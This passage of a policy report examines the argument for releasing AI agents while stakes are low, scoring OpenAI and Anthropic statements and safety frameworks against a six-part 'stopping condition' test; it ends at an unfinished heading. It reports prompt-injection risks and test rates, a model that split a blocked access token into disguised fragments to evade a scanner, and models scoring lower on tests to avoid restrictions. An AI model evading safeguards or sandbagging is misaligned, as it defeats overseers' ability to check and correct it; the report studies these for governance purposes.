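# Stopping conditions in the argument for releasing AI agents while the stakes are low

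## What is the argument, and what would count as a stopping condition?

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions with tools such as a web browser, a code shell or an email account, over several steps, without a person directing each one. A chatbot asked for a restaurant writes back a list, while an agent can open the booking site, choose a table and type in a card number. In 2024, Anthropic trained one of its Claude models to operate a desktop computer using screenshots. The model counted how many pixels the cursor had to move, clicked, and took its next step from a new screenshot.

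Claude was bad at using a computer. Anthropic's *Developing a computer use model* describes one demonstration in which Claude accidentally stopped a long screen recording and lost the footage, and another in which it left a coding task to look at photographs of Yellowstone National Park. A more serious worry was prompt injection, in which instructions hidden in material an agent reads cause it to act against its user's wishes. Anthropic still released the feature as a public test version, arguing that it is better to face the safety problems early.

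OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, has reasoned in much the same way for longer. It calls its practice iterative deployment, which means releasing successive systems and using what it learns from each to make the next one safer. Sam Altman, its chief executive, applied the idea to agents in an interview at the TED conference in April 2025, which The Singju Post transcribed. In this argument, the low-stakes phase is the period when an agent's failures do little enough harm that developers can learn from them. The structure of the argument determines what would end that phase and what a developer would then have to do.

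### The premises

Developers rarely lay the argument out step by step. Pieced together from their statements, it has five premises:

1. Models are weak now, so an agent's mistakes cost little.
2. Real use reveals failures that tests miss.
3. Lessons from today's models carry over to stronger ones.
4. Access widens only as developers learn those lessons.
5. Someone will notice when the stakes are no longer low, and will act on it.

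If all five hold, releasing agents early is better than keeping them in the laboratory until they are strong and then releasing them to people who have never dealt with weaker ones. In a February 2023 essay, OpenAI described the aim as avoiding a situation with only one chance to get things right. OpenAI also argued that gradual release gives people and institutions time to adapt and spreads the benefits. Those may be good reasons to release an agent, but they are not evidence that its failures will do little harm.

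The claim about weak models conflates how capable an agent is with how much harm its mistakes can do. Claude was weak at using computers in 2024, scoring 14.9% on OSWorld, a test of everyday computer tasks, against roughly 70–75% for people. But the harm a mistake can do also depends on what the agent can reach, so a weak model with the password to a company's bank account is already outside the low-stakes phase. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) lists three features of an agent's surroundings that matter here: how critical the connected systems are, what resources the agent can access, and which actions it has permission to take. The list concerns AI systems escaping human control, but it applies equally well to ordinary accidents. Altman made a similar point at TED when he said that mistakes become "much higher stakes" once an AI can click around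 a person's computer.

The best-supported premise is that real use reveals failures that tests miss. OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) says the company prepared for people using GPT-3 to write political disinformation, but then encountered many other kinds of misuse, including spam for dubious medical products and role-playing of racist fantasies. OpenAI had also capped the length of generated text as a defence, but a pilot study found that the caps had little effect on violations of its rules. Bengio and colleagues agree that some agent failures may appear only in real use. They add that testing before release has become harder because models now more often distinguish tests from real use.

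Use can reveal failures without being public. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes failures that earlier evaluations had missed and that came to light while only the company's own staff had access, under monitoring. That is evidence for small trials but not for wide release. Misuse is different, because employees are unlikely to try selling quack remedies with the company's model. A developer probably does need to give outsiders access to learn how they would misuse it.

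The premise that lessons carry over from one model to the next has the weakest support. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* concedes that insights from earlier models are "useful but not definitive" for later ones. In the company's 2026 case, for example, previous models that hit the limits of a sandbox (a closed-off computing environment) would stop and go back to the user, but the new model often kept trying. Once, when a scanner blocked it for using an access token, it split the token into two disguised fragments and reassembled them later. A developer who had correctly concluded that the older models stop when blocked would have been wrong to expect the same of the new one. Lessons about method, such as how to turn an incident into a new test, probably carry over better than lessons about how models behave.

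The argument assumes that AI abilities improve gradually, which is disputed. OpenAI says it once expected a sudden jump from toy systems to world-changing ones, and held back its GPT-2 model for that reason. It now expects a continuous series of systems, each resembling the one before, and on that view studying the current system is the way to make the next one safe. If abilities instead arrive in jumps, the low-stakes phase could end between two releases, without any warning signs in the earlier one.

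The claim that access widens only as developers learn has a basis in practice. OpenAI began GPT-3 as a private trial and dropped the waiting list once it was more confident that it could detect misuse. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes three stages, from research through internal use to outside release, with a safety review before a model moves up. Outsiders mostly have to trust that developers are learning. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) covers 30 released agents, of which 25 had no published internal safety results and 23 had no information on third-party testing. The largest developers did most of the reporting, so these gaps are more typical of the industry at large than of OpenAI or Anthropic.

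A stopping condition also depends on who bears the burden of proof. Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, objected to the company's 2025 account of iterative deployment because he thought it tipped the company towards releasing models unless incontrovertible evidence showed an immediate danger (Fortune, 2025). On that reading, a developer does not have to show that it has learned anything before it widens access.

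The last premise, that someone will notice when the stakes have risen, usually goes unstated. OpenAI's 2023 essay comes close to it by remarking that the balance of benefit and harm could shift and that the company's plans would then change. The other four premises depend on this one. The claim that models are weak now can become false, so someone has to keep checking it. Real use exposes failures that tests miss, which is a reason to release an agent while those failures do little harm, but a reason to hold it back once they do serious harm. Lessons that carry over fairly well are good enough only while a developer can tolerate being wrong about some of them. And a rule that access widens with learning specifies when to go forward but not when to stop.

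People also cannot count on noticing when the low-stakes phase ends. Bengio and colleagues describe experiments in which models scored lower than usual on tests of ability when told that high scores would bring restrictions. They also describe an "evidence dilemma" in which AI systems improve quickly while evidence about their risks builds up slowly. Acting early may entrench measures that do not work, but waiting may leave people exposed to those risks. A developer that waits until the low-stakes phase has obviously ended will probably act late.

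### Introducing a capability and widening access

Two different arguments go by the same description, and they need different things to be complete.

The introduction argument, which Anthropic used in 2024, is about timing. The company sorts its models into AI Safety Levels, numbered tiers of required safeguards that get stricter as models become more dangerous, and Claude was then at level 2. Anthropic reasoned that it was better to add computer use at that stage than to add it for the first time to a future model that would need level 3 or 4 safeguards because it would pose catastrophic risks. The argument rests on the assumption that the capability is coming in any case, so the only question is which model should have it first.

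The argument for releasing agents while the stakes are low rests on a fact about present models, so it needs a date, or at least an event, after which nobody may use it to justify adding something new. Anthropic's version nearly has one, since somebody could in principle record when models come to need level 3 safeguards. But the argument covers a single decision. It doesn't justify leaving computer use switched on in a model several generations stronger, or extending it from a few developers to millions of customers. The 2024 post says that computer use might make the risks of such models worse, and promises suitable safety measures at every stage. It does not say what level of risk would lead Anthropic to withdraw the feature.

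The expansion argument is a standing policy of widening access, learning from the results, and using what is learned to widen access further. It is the general form of OpenAI's iterative deployment, and it has no last step. Suppose a company gives an agent to a thousand users. If nothing goes wrong, the company has evidence that ten thousand would be safe. If something does go wrong, it studies the failure and repairs the agent, and what it learned is again a reason to go to ten thousand. Both outcomes favor expansion, so it is fair to ask whether any evidence could count against the policy.

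The policy needs a halt rule, meaning some result of a release after which access stops growing until the developer has shown something specific. An end date would not solve the problem, because the policy does not depend on one fact about one generation of models. Someone could accept Anthropic's reasoning about computer use in 2024 and still reject open-ended expansion. The danger is that the first gradually leads to the second, so that an agent is released because models are weak and stays on the market, with more users and more permissions, after they have become strong.

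### The six parts

A stopping condition is a statement made in advance that a specified observation will lead to a specified halt, limit or rollback. The field already has two similar tools, risk thresholds and if-then commitments. Bengio and colleagues define risk thresholds as limits that separate acceptable from unacceptable risks and trigger specific actions when a system exceeds them. An if-then commitment is a promise that if a model shows a given capability, given safeguards or a halt will follow. Both specify something to measure, a value and an action. To tell whether a developer had kept its word, an outsider would also need to know who decides, how soon, and what would allow work to resume. This report uses these six parts as its test for a stopping condition. The test is the report's own, and no developer has agreed to it.

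A town that lets people swim in its lake can fill in all six. The figures are invented.

| Part | At the lake |
|---|---|
| What to measure | Gut bacteria in a water sample, every Monday |
| Value that triggers action | More than 1,000 per 100 millilitres |
| Who decides | The county health officer, from the laboratory's result |
| Action | Close the water to swimmers |
| Time allowed | By noon on the day the result arrives |
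| Restart criterion | Two samples below 500, taken three days apart |

Even if the town chose a foolish number, it has a stopping condition, and because the number is public, a doctor can write to the council and say that it should be 300. The man who rents out the pedal boats also doesn't decide when the lake closes. He may be honest, but he loses a day's income whenever it does.

Developers often make promises like "we will be more cautious as systems improve." This promise does not define improvement. A model can get better at desktop tasks, work unattended for longer, or gain permission to spend money, and these need not rise together. The promise also sets no threshold value, so caution can grow a little with every release without ever leading to a halt. The company that earns money from the release decides whether to act. "More cautious" could mean another week of testing, an extra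 confirmation box or taking the product off the market, and a company that had done any of these could say it had kept its promise. With no time limit, the caution may come after the launch it was meant to govern. There is also no restart criterion, so a company that does pause can resume whenever it likes and call the problem solved.

A company can behave well without such a stopping condition. OpenAI paused access to its long-running model in 2026 after seeing it misbehave, and by its own account tested new safeguards before restoring limited access. But nobody outside the company could have said beforehand which behaviour would lead to a pause, or held OpenAI to one if it had not paused.

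Choosing what to measure takes more thought for agents than for lakes. A capability threshold is a level of measured model ability at which a policy requires some action, such as success at a set of hacking tasks. A failure trigger is an observed event or failure rate that also requires action, such as an agent getting out of its sandbox. Anyone who defends early release by saying that real use reveals what tests miss has a reason to want failure triggers, because thresholds based on tests before release will miss the same things. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) similarly calls for adaptive deployment criteria that apply throughout a system's life as agents move into high-stakes work. Adaptive criteria are sensible for a technology that changes this fast, but they do not really constrain a developer that may change them as soon as they require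 action.

### What stops, exactly

Imagine an agent that reads invoices and pays them for 10,000 small firms. One morning it pays a forged one.

The developer could add a safeguard, such as having the agent ask a person before each payment. All 10,000 firms would keep the product and more could join. It could halt expansion, so that existing customers keep the agent but no new firms get it and it gains no new powers. Or it could roll back access, by removing the agent's power to make payments or by returning to the 500 firms that tried the product first. In its 2026 case, OpenAI combined several of these responses. It withdrew access, built new tests and a monitor that could interrupt the model's work, and then let a limited group back in. A developer usually gives up least by adding a safeguard, and if it has made only a vague promise of caution, it can choose that response every time.

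Declaring the low-stakes phase over means judging that failures of this sort now do too much harm to be an acceptable way to learn. That judgement does not by itself withdraw the agent from any firm, and a developer can halt or roll back a release while the stakes are still low because the product is broken. Once the phase ends, the developer may still want to widen access, and may be right to, but it can no longer justify doing so on the grounds that mistakes do little harm. It would need another justification, such as a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough for a stated use.

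## What have developers said would end the low-stakes phase?

OpenAI and Anthropic have both said publicly that the stakes will rise as AI improves. In the statements below, neither company named a test result or a failure that would make it stop widening access to an agent. Some of the wording is still much better than a promise to be careful, and the two companies left out different parts of a stopping condition.

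### OpenAI in 2023

Sam Altman made the low-stakes argument in January 2023, two years before OpenAI released its first browser agent. The journalist Connie Loizos asked him what had given him the confidence to release OpenAI's existing systems. According to the *Transcript of Sam Altman’s interview touching on AI safety*, he mentioned external auditors and testers who try to break the models, then said society should start dealing with the changes ChatGPT was causing "now where the stakes are still relatively low", because the alternative was to meet a much stronger system in a few years with no time to adjust.

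Altman's example was education. A pupil who hands in an essay by ChatGPT does limited damage, and the school can change how it sets exams. The same reasoning may not cover software that can empty a mailbox. Altman thought the reasoning had a limit, and said later in the interview that artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI defines as AI generally smarter than humans, would need its own safety methods because "the irreversible situations are so easy to imagine". But he also expected the approach to AGI to be gradual and blurry, with people holding "hugely different opinions" about when it had arrived. If he was right, that is a reason to agree on a marker early, because people who cannot agree on whether they have reached a dangerous point are unlikely to agree to stop there.

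Loizos also asked about GPT-4, which OpenAI had not yet released. Altman said it would come out "when we are confident that we can do it safely and responsibly", and it was out by late March. His condition at least puts the burden of proof on OpenAI, which has to become confident before it releases anything, but nobody outside the company can check its confidence.

In the February 2023 essay, OpenAI came closer to stating a stopping condition. It wrote that the balance between the upsides and downsides of releasing models "could shift, in which case we would significantly change our plans around continuous deployment". Its examples of downsides were empowering malicious actors, social and economic disruption, and speeding up an unsafe race. This appears to go further than a promise of extra caution, since OpenAI accepted that continuous deployment itself might have to change.

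The balance of benefits and harms is an odd test for the low-stakes argument, though, because that argument depends on mistakes doing little damage. As agents become more capable, their mistakes do more damage, but they also do more useful work when nothing goes wrong. The benefits could therefore outweigh the harms for years after the mistakes had stopped being minor, and OpenAI could go on releasing agents without the balance ever having shifted.

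In the same essay, from 2023, OpenAI itself asked for stopping conditions. It wanted "public standards about when an AGI effort should stop a training run", when a model is safe to release, and when to pull one from use. It also named a quantity that could be tracked, the ratio of safety progress to capability progress, which it said needed to increase. It did not define either kind of progress or say what it would do if the ratio fell.

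A few weeks later, the journalist Kara Swisher asked Sam Altman why the stakes weren't already high. New York magazine published the interview in spring 2023 as *On With Kara Swisher: Sam Altman*. "Relatively is the key word," Altman replied. When she asked what would happen to the stakes if nobody controlled the technology now, he said that OpenAI's systems had become much more powerful over a few years and that the company had become much more cautious about deploying them.

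Whether the low-stakes phase can end depends on what the stakes are low relative to. If Altman meant relative to future systems, the claim will stay true for as long as anyone expects a stronger system, so the phase cannot end. If he meant relative to a fixed amount of harm, the phase can end, but he needed to say how much harm. In the essay, OpenAI also wrote of people working out what they want "while the stakes are relatively low", which is ambiguous in the same way.

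### Anthropic in 2024

Anthropic released computer use in October 2024 on the grounds that its models were still at level 2, a fixed reference point. It had assessed whether computer use added to the severe threats in its Responsible Scaling Policy, and found that the new model stayed at level 2 with this skill. It explained that computer use mainly makes it easier for a model to apply skills it already has, so the company worried more about present-day harms than future ones.

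With a US election coming up, Anthropic also judged that computer use was neither advanced enough nor able to operate at a large enough scale to add to existing risks. It still monitored election-related requests and steered Claude away from posting on social media, registering web domains and using government websites. Its judgment about capability and scale could become false, and Anthropic predicted in the same post that computer use would "rapidly improve".

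Anthropic gave the most definite marker of any statement here, the move to level 3 safeguards, but did not say what would change when that happened. Its models have since passed level 2, and any consequence for computer use had to come from the Responsible Scaling Policy.

Anthropic was explaining why October 2024 was "likely" a better time to start than later. That reasoning can be good without saying when the low-stakes phase would end, so it would be unfair to call the omission a broken or missing promise.

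### OpenAI in March 2025

OpenAI published its fullest account of iterative deployment, *How we think about safety and alignment*, in early March 2025, and by 7 March it was in a dispute over the post. In *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history*, Nolan (2025) reported Brundage's complaint that the company had misdescribed how it handled GPT-2 in 2019. The complaint matters here because GPT-2 is OpenAI's own example of holding a model back.

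In the post, OpenAI said it expected some future cases in which "the model risks become unacceptable even relative to benefits." It would then work to reduce the risks so that people could still have the benefits, and would probably test the model in secure settings as it did so. Instead of a full release, it might deploy the model in a constrained environment, limit it to trusted users, or release tools that the AI had developed and keep the AI itself in-house.

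The 2025 post improves on 2023, when OpenAI said only that it would change its plans, because it lists what those changes might be. The listed options are sensible, since a developer that can choose only between full release and no release will tend to choose full release.

The post is less clear about when any of this would happen. OpenAI did not say how it would tell that a risk had become unacceptable, and it introduced the three options with "may". All three concern how to release a new model, not what to do about an agent that millions of people already use. OpenAI wrote that people must be able to "deactivate capabilities as needed", but did not say when that would be needed. The post also has no real counterpart to the 2023 call for public standards on pulling a model. Instead, OpenAI supported voluntary commitments, including publicly announced safety protocols and recognised industry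 standards. It referred readers to its Preparedness Framework for "clear deployment criteria".

### Operator and the confidence test

When it releases an agent, a company could say what would lead it to widen, maintain or withdraw access, so general essays may be the wrong place to look for an operating rule.

OpenAI released Operator, its first browser agent, on 23 January 2025. It could use its own browser to fill in forms and order groceries. Axios' *OpenAI's new Operator will do web tasks for you* (2025) reported that only US subscribers to the $200-a-month Pro plan could use it, and that OpenAI had limited access for safety reasons and to collect feedback. OpenAI wrote in *Introducing Operator* (2025) that it planned to extend Operator to its cheaper and business plans "once we are confident in its safety and usability at scale".

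That is the closest OpenAI's launch documents for its agents come to a condition for widening access. It has the right form, because access stays narrow until something has happened. But it repeats Altman's GPT-4 test, and OpenAI weakened it elsewhere. In the *Operator System Card* (2025), the safety report that accompanied the launch, OpenAI wrote: "As we learn and improve, we plan to slowly roll this out". In this version, learning moves the rollout forward, and OpenAI did not consider that it might learn something bad.

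OpenAI had numbers it could have used to set a threshold. Before adding safeguards, it ran the model on 100 tasks similar to those it expected from users and found 13 errors that caused some nuisance. Users could have reversed eight of them within minutes. The other five were harder to undo or possibly severe, including an email to the wrong person and a medication reminder with the wrong date. OpenAI then trained the model to ask for confirmation before acting, and estimated that this cut the risk by about 90%.

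OpenAI also tested the model against prompt injection. On 31 scenarios that had fooled earlier versions, the finished model was susceptible 23% of the time, compared with 62% without mitigations. As a further defence, OpenAI added a separate monitor that paused the agent when it detected a suspicious screen. The monitor caught 99% of the attacks in a set of 77.

With figures like these, OpenAI could have said it would keep Operator limited to Pro users until, to invent some numbers, susceptibility fell below 10% on fresh scenarios and severe mistakes fell below one in a thousand tasks, but it published the measurements without a pass mark. In May 2025, when it moved Operator to its newer o3 model, OpenAI reported that susceptibility had fallen from 23% to 20% on the same test, a difference of about one scenario out of 31. Readers had no stated standard for judging whether that improvement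 justified a wider release.

The safety page for Operator included one hard rule, taken from the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI could deploy only models that scored "medium" or below after safeguards. The scores covered risks such as biological weapons and cyberattacks, so errors such as sending emails to the wrong person would not have blocked deployment under this rule.

Developers could also have defined "weak" with a number. OpenAI's *Computer-Using Agent* (2025) reported that Operator's model scored 38.1% on OSWorld, where Claude had scored 14.9% three months earlier and people scored 72.4%. If a developer had decided in October 2024 to call agents weak as long as the best of them scored less than half as well as people, it would have had to stop by January 2025. Half may be a poor threshold, but the example shows how quickly a reasonable-looking description can become outdated when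 nobody has attached a number to it.

OpenAI has nonetheless held back agent releases out of caution. The Decoder reported in January 2025 that concerns about prompt injection had apparently delayed Operator, and that OpenAI's co-founder Wojciech Zaremba had criticised Anthropic for releasing its own agent without proper safeguards. If the report is right, OpenAI was applying some standard that Anthropic's release would have failed. OpenAI also released deep research, an agent that browses the web and writes up what it finds, to Pro users first, and did more human and automated testing before releasing it more widely. The Operator case also shows that two leading companies could disagree, within a few months, about whether much the same technology was ready, with no public standard to settle the matter.

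### ChatGPT agent

On 17 July 2025, OpenAI combined Operator and deep research into ChatGPT agent, gave it a terminal for running code, and let it read from connected services such as Gmail. Pro, Plus and Team subscribers were to get it within days, and businesses and schools within weeks.

OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT agent* (2025) describes stronger safeguards where one would expect an explanation of how the company had become confident. OpenAI conceded that the new tools and larger audience meant "its overall risk profile is higher". It had expanded the agent's powers and its set of users at the same time. If the agent then causes more trouble, it is hard to tell which change was responsible, which is a drawback in a release meant partly for learning.

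OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) compares the agent with the original Operator and the version running on o3, with mixed results. Higher scores are better on every test.

| Test | Original Operator | Operator on o3 | ChatGPT agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores irrelevant instructions on web pages (visual browser) | 82% | 89% | 95% |
| Resists attempts to steal data already in the conversation | 75% | 80% | 78% |
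| Resists attempts to make it fetch private data and leak it | 58% | 75% | 67% |
| Refuses high-stakes financial tasks, such as account transfers | 92% | 98% | 89% |

ChatGPT agent did worse on three of the four tests than the agent it replaced. The injection tests covered only the model's behaviour, without the monitors, filters and confirmation prompts around it, so the whole product may well have been safer than these figures suggest. The agent also asked for confirmation before completing a financial transaction in every tested case. Still, if OpenAI had published a rule that no safety score may fall when access widens, it would have had to wait or explain in public why the drop didn't matter.

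When OpenAI did mention future changes to its limits, it meant loosening them. In sensitive settings such as a logged-in email account, ChatGPT agent paused if the user stopped watching. The terminal could make only a few kinds of network request, and ChatGPT's memory was off. OpenAI wrote that it "may revisit" each restriction, and its launch post said it would keep adjusting how much oversight users had to provide, to make the agent more useful while keeping it safe. A company can reasonably start strict and announce what it might relax later, but it could also announce what would make it tighten its limits.

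The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, found seven attacks on OpenAI's biological safeguards that worked generally and not just for one request. OpenAI patched all seven. For problems discovered after launch, it set up a "rapid remediation protocol", in which a team assesses and fixes each new vulnerability. Unlike most of the statements here, this protocol has both a trigger and an action, but the action is always a repair. OpenAI did not describe a number of vulnerabilities, or a length of time without a fix, that would lead it to take the agent off the market.

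OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent as having reached its "High" threshold in biology and chemistry, at which a model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, although it had no definitive evidence that the agent could do this. *ChatGPT Agent*, an analysis by AI Lab Watch, noted that for the first time OpenAI was calling a system safe because of its safeguards, not just because the model lacked the relevant abilities.

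I take this to be the most important fact in the launch documents, though OpenAI did not present it as one about iterative deployment.

The low-stakes argument assumes that models are weak. By July 2025 OpenAI was no longer willing to rely on that assumption in biology, but it widened access anyway, relying on its safeguards instead. That may have been justified, but the justification has the form of a safety case rather than a low-stakes argument.

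For everyday risks, Altman left part of the decision to users. According to PC Gamer, he said on launch day that he would not recommend the agent for "high-stakes uses or with a lot of personal information" until OpenAI had a chance to study and improve it "in the wild". The Decoder quoted him advising users to give agents only the access a task requires, and saying it was important to "begin learning from contact with reality". This approach relies on careful users to keep the stakes low. The advice was sound, but OpenAI was also offering those users a way to connect the agent to their email. Altman's launch-day remark implied a period of study, but he didn't say what the study would have to find.

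### Atlas

Three months later, on 21 October 2025, OpenAI released Atlas, a web browser with ChatGPT built in. Its agent mode worked inside the user's own browser. CyberInsider reported that agent mode was a preview for Plus, Pro and Business users, and that the agent could not run code, download files or install extensions. These restrictions firmly limit the damage a mistake can do, and they probably protect against ordinary accidents better than a paragraph urging caution.

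A notice in OpenAI's Atlas browser warned users that "there is always some risk that attackers could successfully break our safeguards", according to Axios' *What to know about Atlas, OpenAI's new web browser* (2025). In *Dane Stuckey (OpenAI CISO) on prompt injection risks for ChatGPT Atlas* (2025), the programmer Simon Willison complained that the launch post mostly left prompt injection to the July system card, though OpenAI's security chief soon gave more detail. As far as Willison could tell at launch, the main defence was to expect users to watch the agent at all times. He wrote that he would not trust any browser agent until security researchers had given it "a very thorough beating".

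In December, OpenAI conceded that prompt injection, much like scams on the web, is "unlikely to ever be fully ‘solved’" (Fortune, 2025). This affects what a stopping condition could look like. OpenAI responded by training an automated attacker with reinforcement learning to find weaknesses, so that it could patch them before criminals used them (*Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks*, 2025).

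If OpenAI is right, nobody can sensibly promise to hold agents back until prompt injection is solved. A workable condition has to specify a tolerable rate of successful attacks, based on what the agent can access. A rate of one successful attack in a thousand might be fine for an agent that compares hotel prices but intolerable for one that can read a lawyer's email. The comparison with scams supports this approach, since a bank that cannot eliminate fraud can still limit transfers.

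OpenAI has since retired Atlas. The notice on *Introducing ChatGPT Atlas* (2025) gives no reason, so the retirement is not evidence that OpenAI withdrew it for safety reasons.

### Scoring the statements

For each case, the table shows how fully the wording closest to a stopping condition covers the six parts of one. "Partly" means a reader can tell what sort of thing the company had in mind but could not check it. Under "who decides", "partly" means the company would judge for itself but did not name a person or body.

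| Statement | What to measure | Value | Who decides | Action | Time allowed | Restart criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altman, January 2023: release GPT-4 when "confident" | Partly | No | Partly | Partly | No | No |
| OpenAI, February 2023: the balance "could shift" | Partly | No | Partly | Partly | No | No |
| Altman, spring 2023: more caution as power grows | Partly | No | Partly | No | No | No |
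| Anthropic, October 2024: introduce computer use at level 2 | Yes | Yes | Partly | No | No | No |
| OpenAI, January 2025: widen Operator when "confident" | Partly | No | Partly | Partly | No | No |
| OpenAI, March 2025: risks may become "unacceptable" | Partly | No | Partly | Partly | No | No |
| OpenAI, July 2025: "may revisit" ChatGPT agent's limits | Partly | No | Partly | No | No | No |

Some of these scores are debatable. For example, the two "confident" statements arguably deserve a full mark for action, since they imply that access stays the same in the meantime. Atlas has no row because the statements quoted above warn users or describe repairs and were never meant as conditions.

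Anthropic gave a threshold but didn't say what it would do when a model reached it, while OpenAI listed actions without saying what would trigger them. Together, they would make about half a stopping condition: when a model needs level 3 safeguards, limit its use of computers to trusted customers. A full condition would also say who decides, how quickly, and what would restore access for everyone else. No statement in the table covers the speed of the decision or the restoring of access.

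The scores are based on Anthropic's 2024 post, OpenAI's two general statements, OpenAI's launch documents for Operator and ChatGPT agent, and Altman's two interviews. The comparison excludes Google's agents and Anthropic's later browser and desktop products, so the table does not support conclusions about the industry as a whole.

A "No" also does not show that a company had no rule. Developers may keep rules private, and OpenAI plainly had some. In the ChatGPT agent system card, OpenAI disclosed that 16 of 179 submissions from expert testers had exceeded its "internal thresholds for biological risk", and that before launch it had either patched each problem or decided on review that the content was allowed. It also mentioned a fuller internal report on its safeguards, parts of which it withheld because they could help attackers. That is a fair reason to keep some details secret, but a weaker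 one for withholding the rate of wrongly sent emails at which an agent would lose access to people's mailboxes, if OpenAI had set one.

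## Do the developers' safety frameworks supply the missing conditions?

OpenAI's March 2025 post referred readers to its Preparedness Framework for deployment criteria, and Anthropic took level 2 from its Responsible Scaling Policy. Both documents are safety frameworks, published policies that link what a model can do to the safeguards it must have. The developers can therefore make a strong case that the stopping conditions already exist and that a launch post doesn't need to repeat them.

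Much of that reply is right. The frameworks name dangerous abilities and the duties that follow from them, and both companies have acted on their frameworks even when doing so put them at some disadvantage. But the frameworks mostly cover catastrophes, and the low-stakes argument also has to cover an agent's everyday mistakes.

### If-then commitments

Holden Karnofsky, who later joined Anthropic, explained the idea behind the frameworks in two 2024 papers for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank. His main example in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* was a model that could walk a novice through building a weapon of mass destruction. If a model can do that, its developer must keep ordinary users from easily getting that help. A developer can make this promise before anyone knows when such a model will arrive. People who expect it in two years and people who expect it in twenty can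 agree on the promise, and nobody has to pay for heavy safeguards on models that don't need them.

In his second paper, *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, Karnofsky looked for abilities that could serve as the "if" in an if-then commitment. Developers had to be able to test for them, and they needed a plausible link to a specific kind of catastrophe.

This kind of promise suits the low-stakes argument because the developer decides in advance what to do when models stop being weak. But the "then" part need not be a halt. In Karnofsky's example, a developer could keep the promise by filtering answers about nerve agents while still selling the model to everyone.

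Sixteen companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, went further at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. In the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, they promised to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. This is a clear commitment to stop, but it is voluntary, and each company chooses its own thresholds and judges whether it has stayed below them.

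### The texts in force

Anthropic published its first framework in September 2023. In it, the company committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI policy research centre GovAI. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026 and had reached version 3.4 by July.

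Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has four thresholds. The first is a model that can significantly help people with basic technical training to make chemical or biological weapons, and the second is a model that can substitute for the rare experts needed to invent new weapons of these kinds. The third concerns AI systems with enough access and independence to commit sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe more likely. The fourth is AI that automates research in fields such as weapons development or AI itself. For each threshold, Anthropic separately lists what it plans to do regardless of its rivals' actions and what it thinks the whole industry should do.

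The policy also names who decides, which the launch statements leave out. Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the company's risk assessment is adequate and, based on it, what to develop or release. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company. If Anthropic justifies going ahead largely by pointing to the risks other developers already impose, the board and the trust must approve the assessment.

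The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, dated 15 April 2025, tracks biological and chemical abilities, cyber abilities and AI self-improvement, and has two thresholds for each, High and Critical. A model at High needs adequate safeguards before release, and a model at Critical also needs them during development. Safeguards are adequate if they "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI presented its account of that phrase as a stronger requirement than before.

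In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the framework. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company had concluded that a document written mostly in 2023 no longer fitted its systems. OpenAI does not appear to have published a replacement by December, so the 2025 version is still the one to judge.

Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. It sets "critical capability levels" and uses tests meant to give warning before a model reaches one. In the September 2025 version, a model that reaches a level must have its safety case reviewed before outside release. For models that could greatly speed up AI research, the same review applies to large internal deployments.

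According to Anthropic (2026), California, New York and the European Union have started to require large developers to publish frameworks for catastrophic risk. OpenAI responded with a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, written for the California and EU rules. When it came out in May 2026, OpenAI (2026) described the Preparedness Framework as still the foundation, including for practices that go beyond what the law requires. So the law can require a company to have a framework, but the thresholds that matter most are still in documents that the company writes for itself.

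### From level 2 to level 3

Anthropic's case for computer use in October 2024 depended on its models being at level 2. When it released Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025, it activated the level 3 safeguards as a precaution, because it could no longer rule out that the model had the capabilities described in the threshold, though it had not established that it did. This was an if-then commitment working roughly as intended.

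Anthropic describes the level 3 standard for released models as mainly a defence against people with modest resources who want chemical or biological weapons. To meet it, the company built classifiers, separate models that check Claude's inputs and outputs and block dangerous material. It also tightened security against theft of the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because a thief who had them could run it.

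None of this addressed the everyday risks of computer use. A filter for questions about pathogens won't stop an agent from emailing the wrong person or obeying an instruction hidden in a web page. Computer use stayed available on the stronger model, and in August 2025 Anthropic began testing Claude for Chrome, an agent that works in the user's own browser, with 1,000 subscribers.

On a generous reading, Anthropic did what it had said it would do. It introduced computer use before its models needed level 3 safeguards, and by May 2025 it had seven months of experience with the feature. Anthropic had argued that computer use mostly helps a model apply skills it already has. If so, it makes sense to put safeguards on the dangerous skills, because a model that won't help design a pathogen is not much more dangerous when it can also operate a computer. Anthropic had also promised suitable safety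 measures at each stage, and it delivered them for weapons.

A less generous reading is that the original premise lapsed and nobody remarked on it. One reason for releasing an agent had been that the models were at level 2, which was no longer true. In its February 2026 review of the policy, Anthropic listed computer use among the abilities that had emerged since 2023 and observed that each had brought new risks. It discussed weapons filters when describing what level 3 had achieved, but did not revisit whether the case for computer use still held.

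The generous reading is right about Anthropic's obligations, since the 2024 argument covered only one decision about timing. The other reading matters more for later releases. An argument that assumed level 2 could not justify releasing an agent in August 2025, so Claude for Chrome needed its own justification, with evidence about mistakes and prompt injection in the browser.

The case also shows a weakness in the marker. Level 3 depends largely on what a model knows about weapons, so a model could reach it without getting any better at using a computer. Knowledge of weapons has little to do with how much damage a model does when it misreads a form.

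### Astra and the Critical threshold

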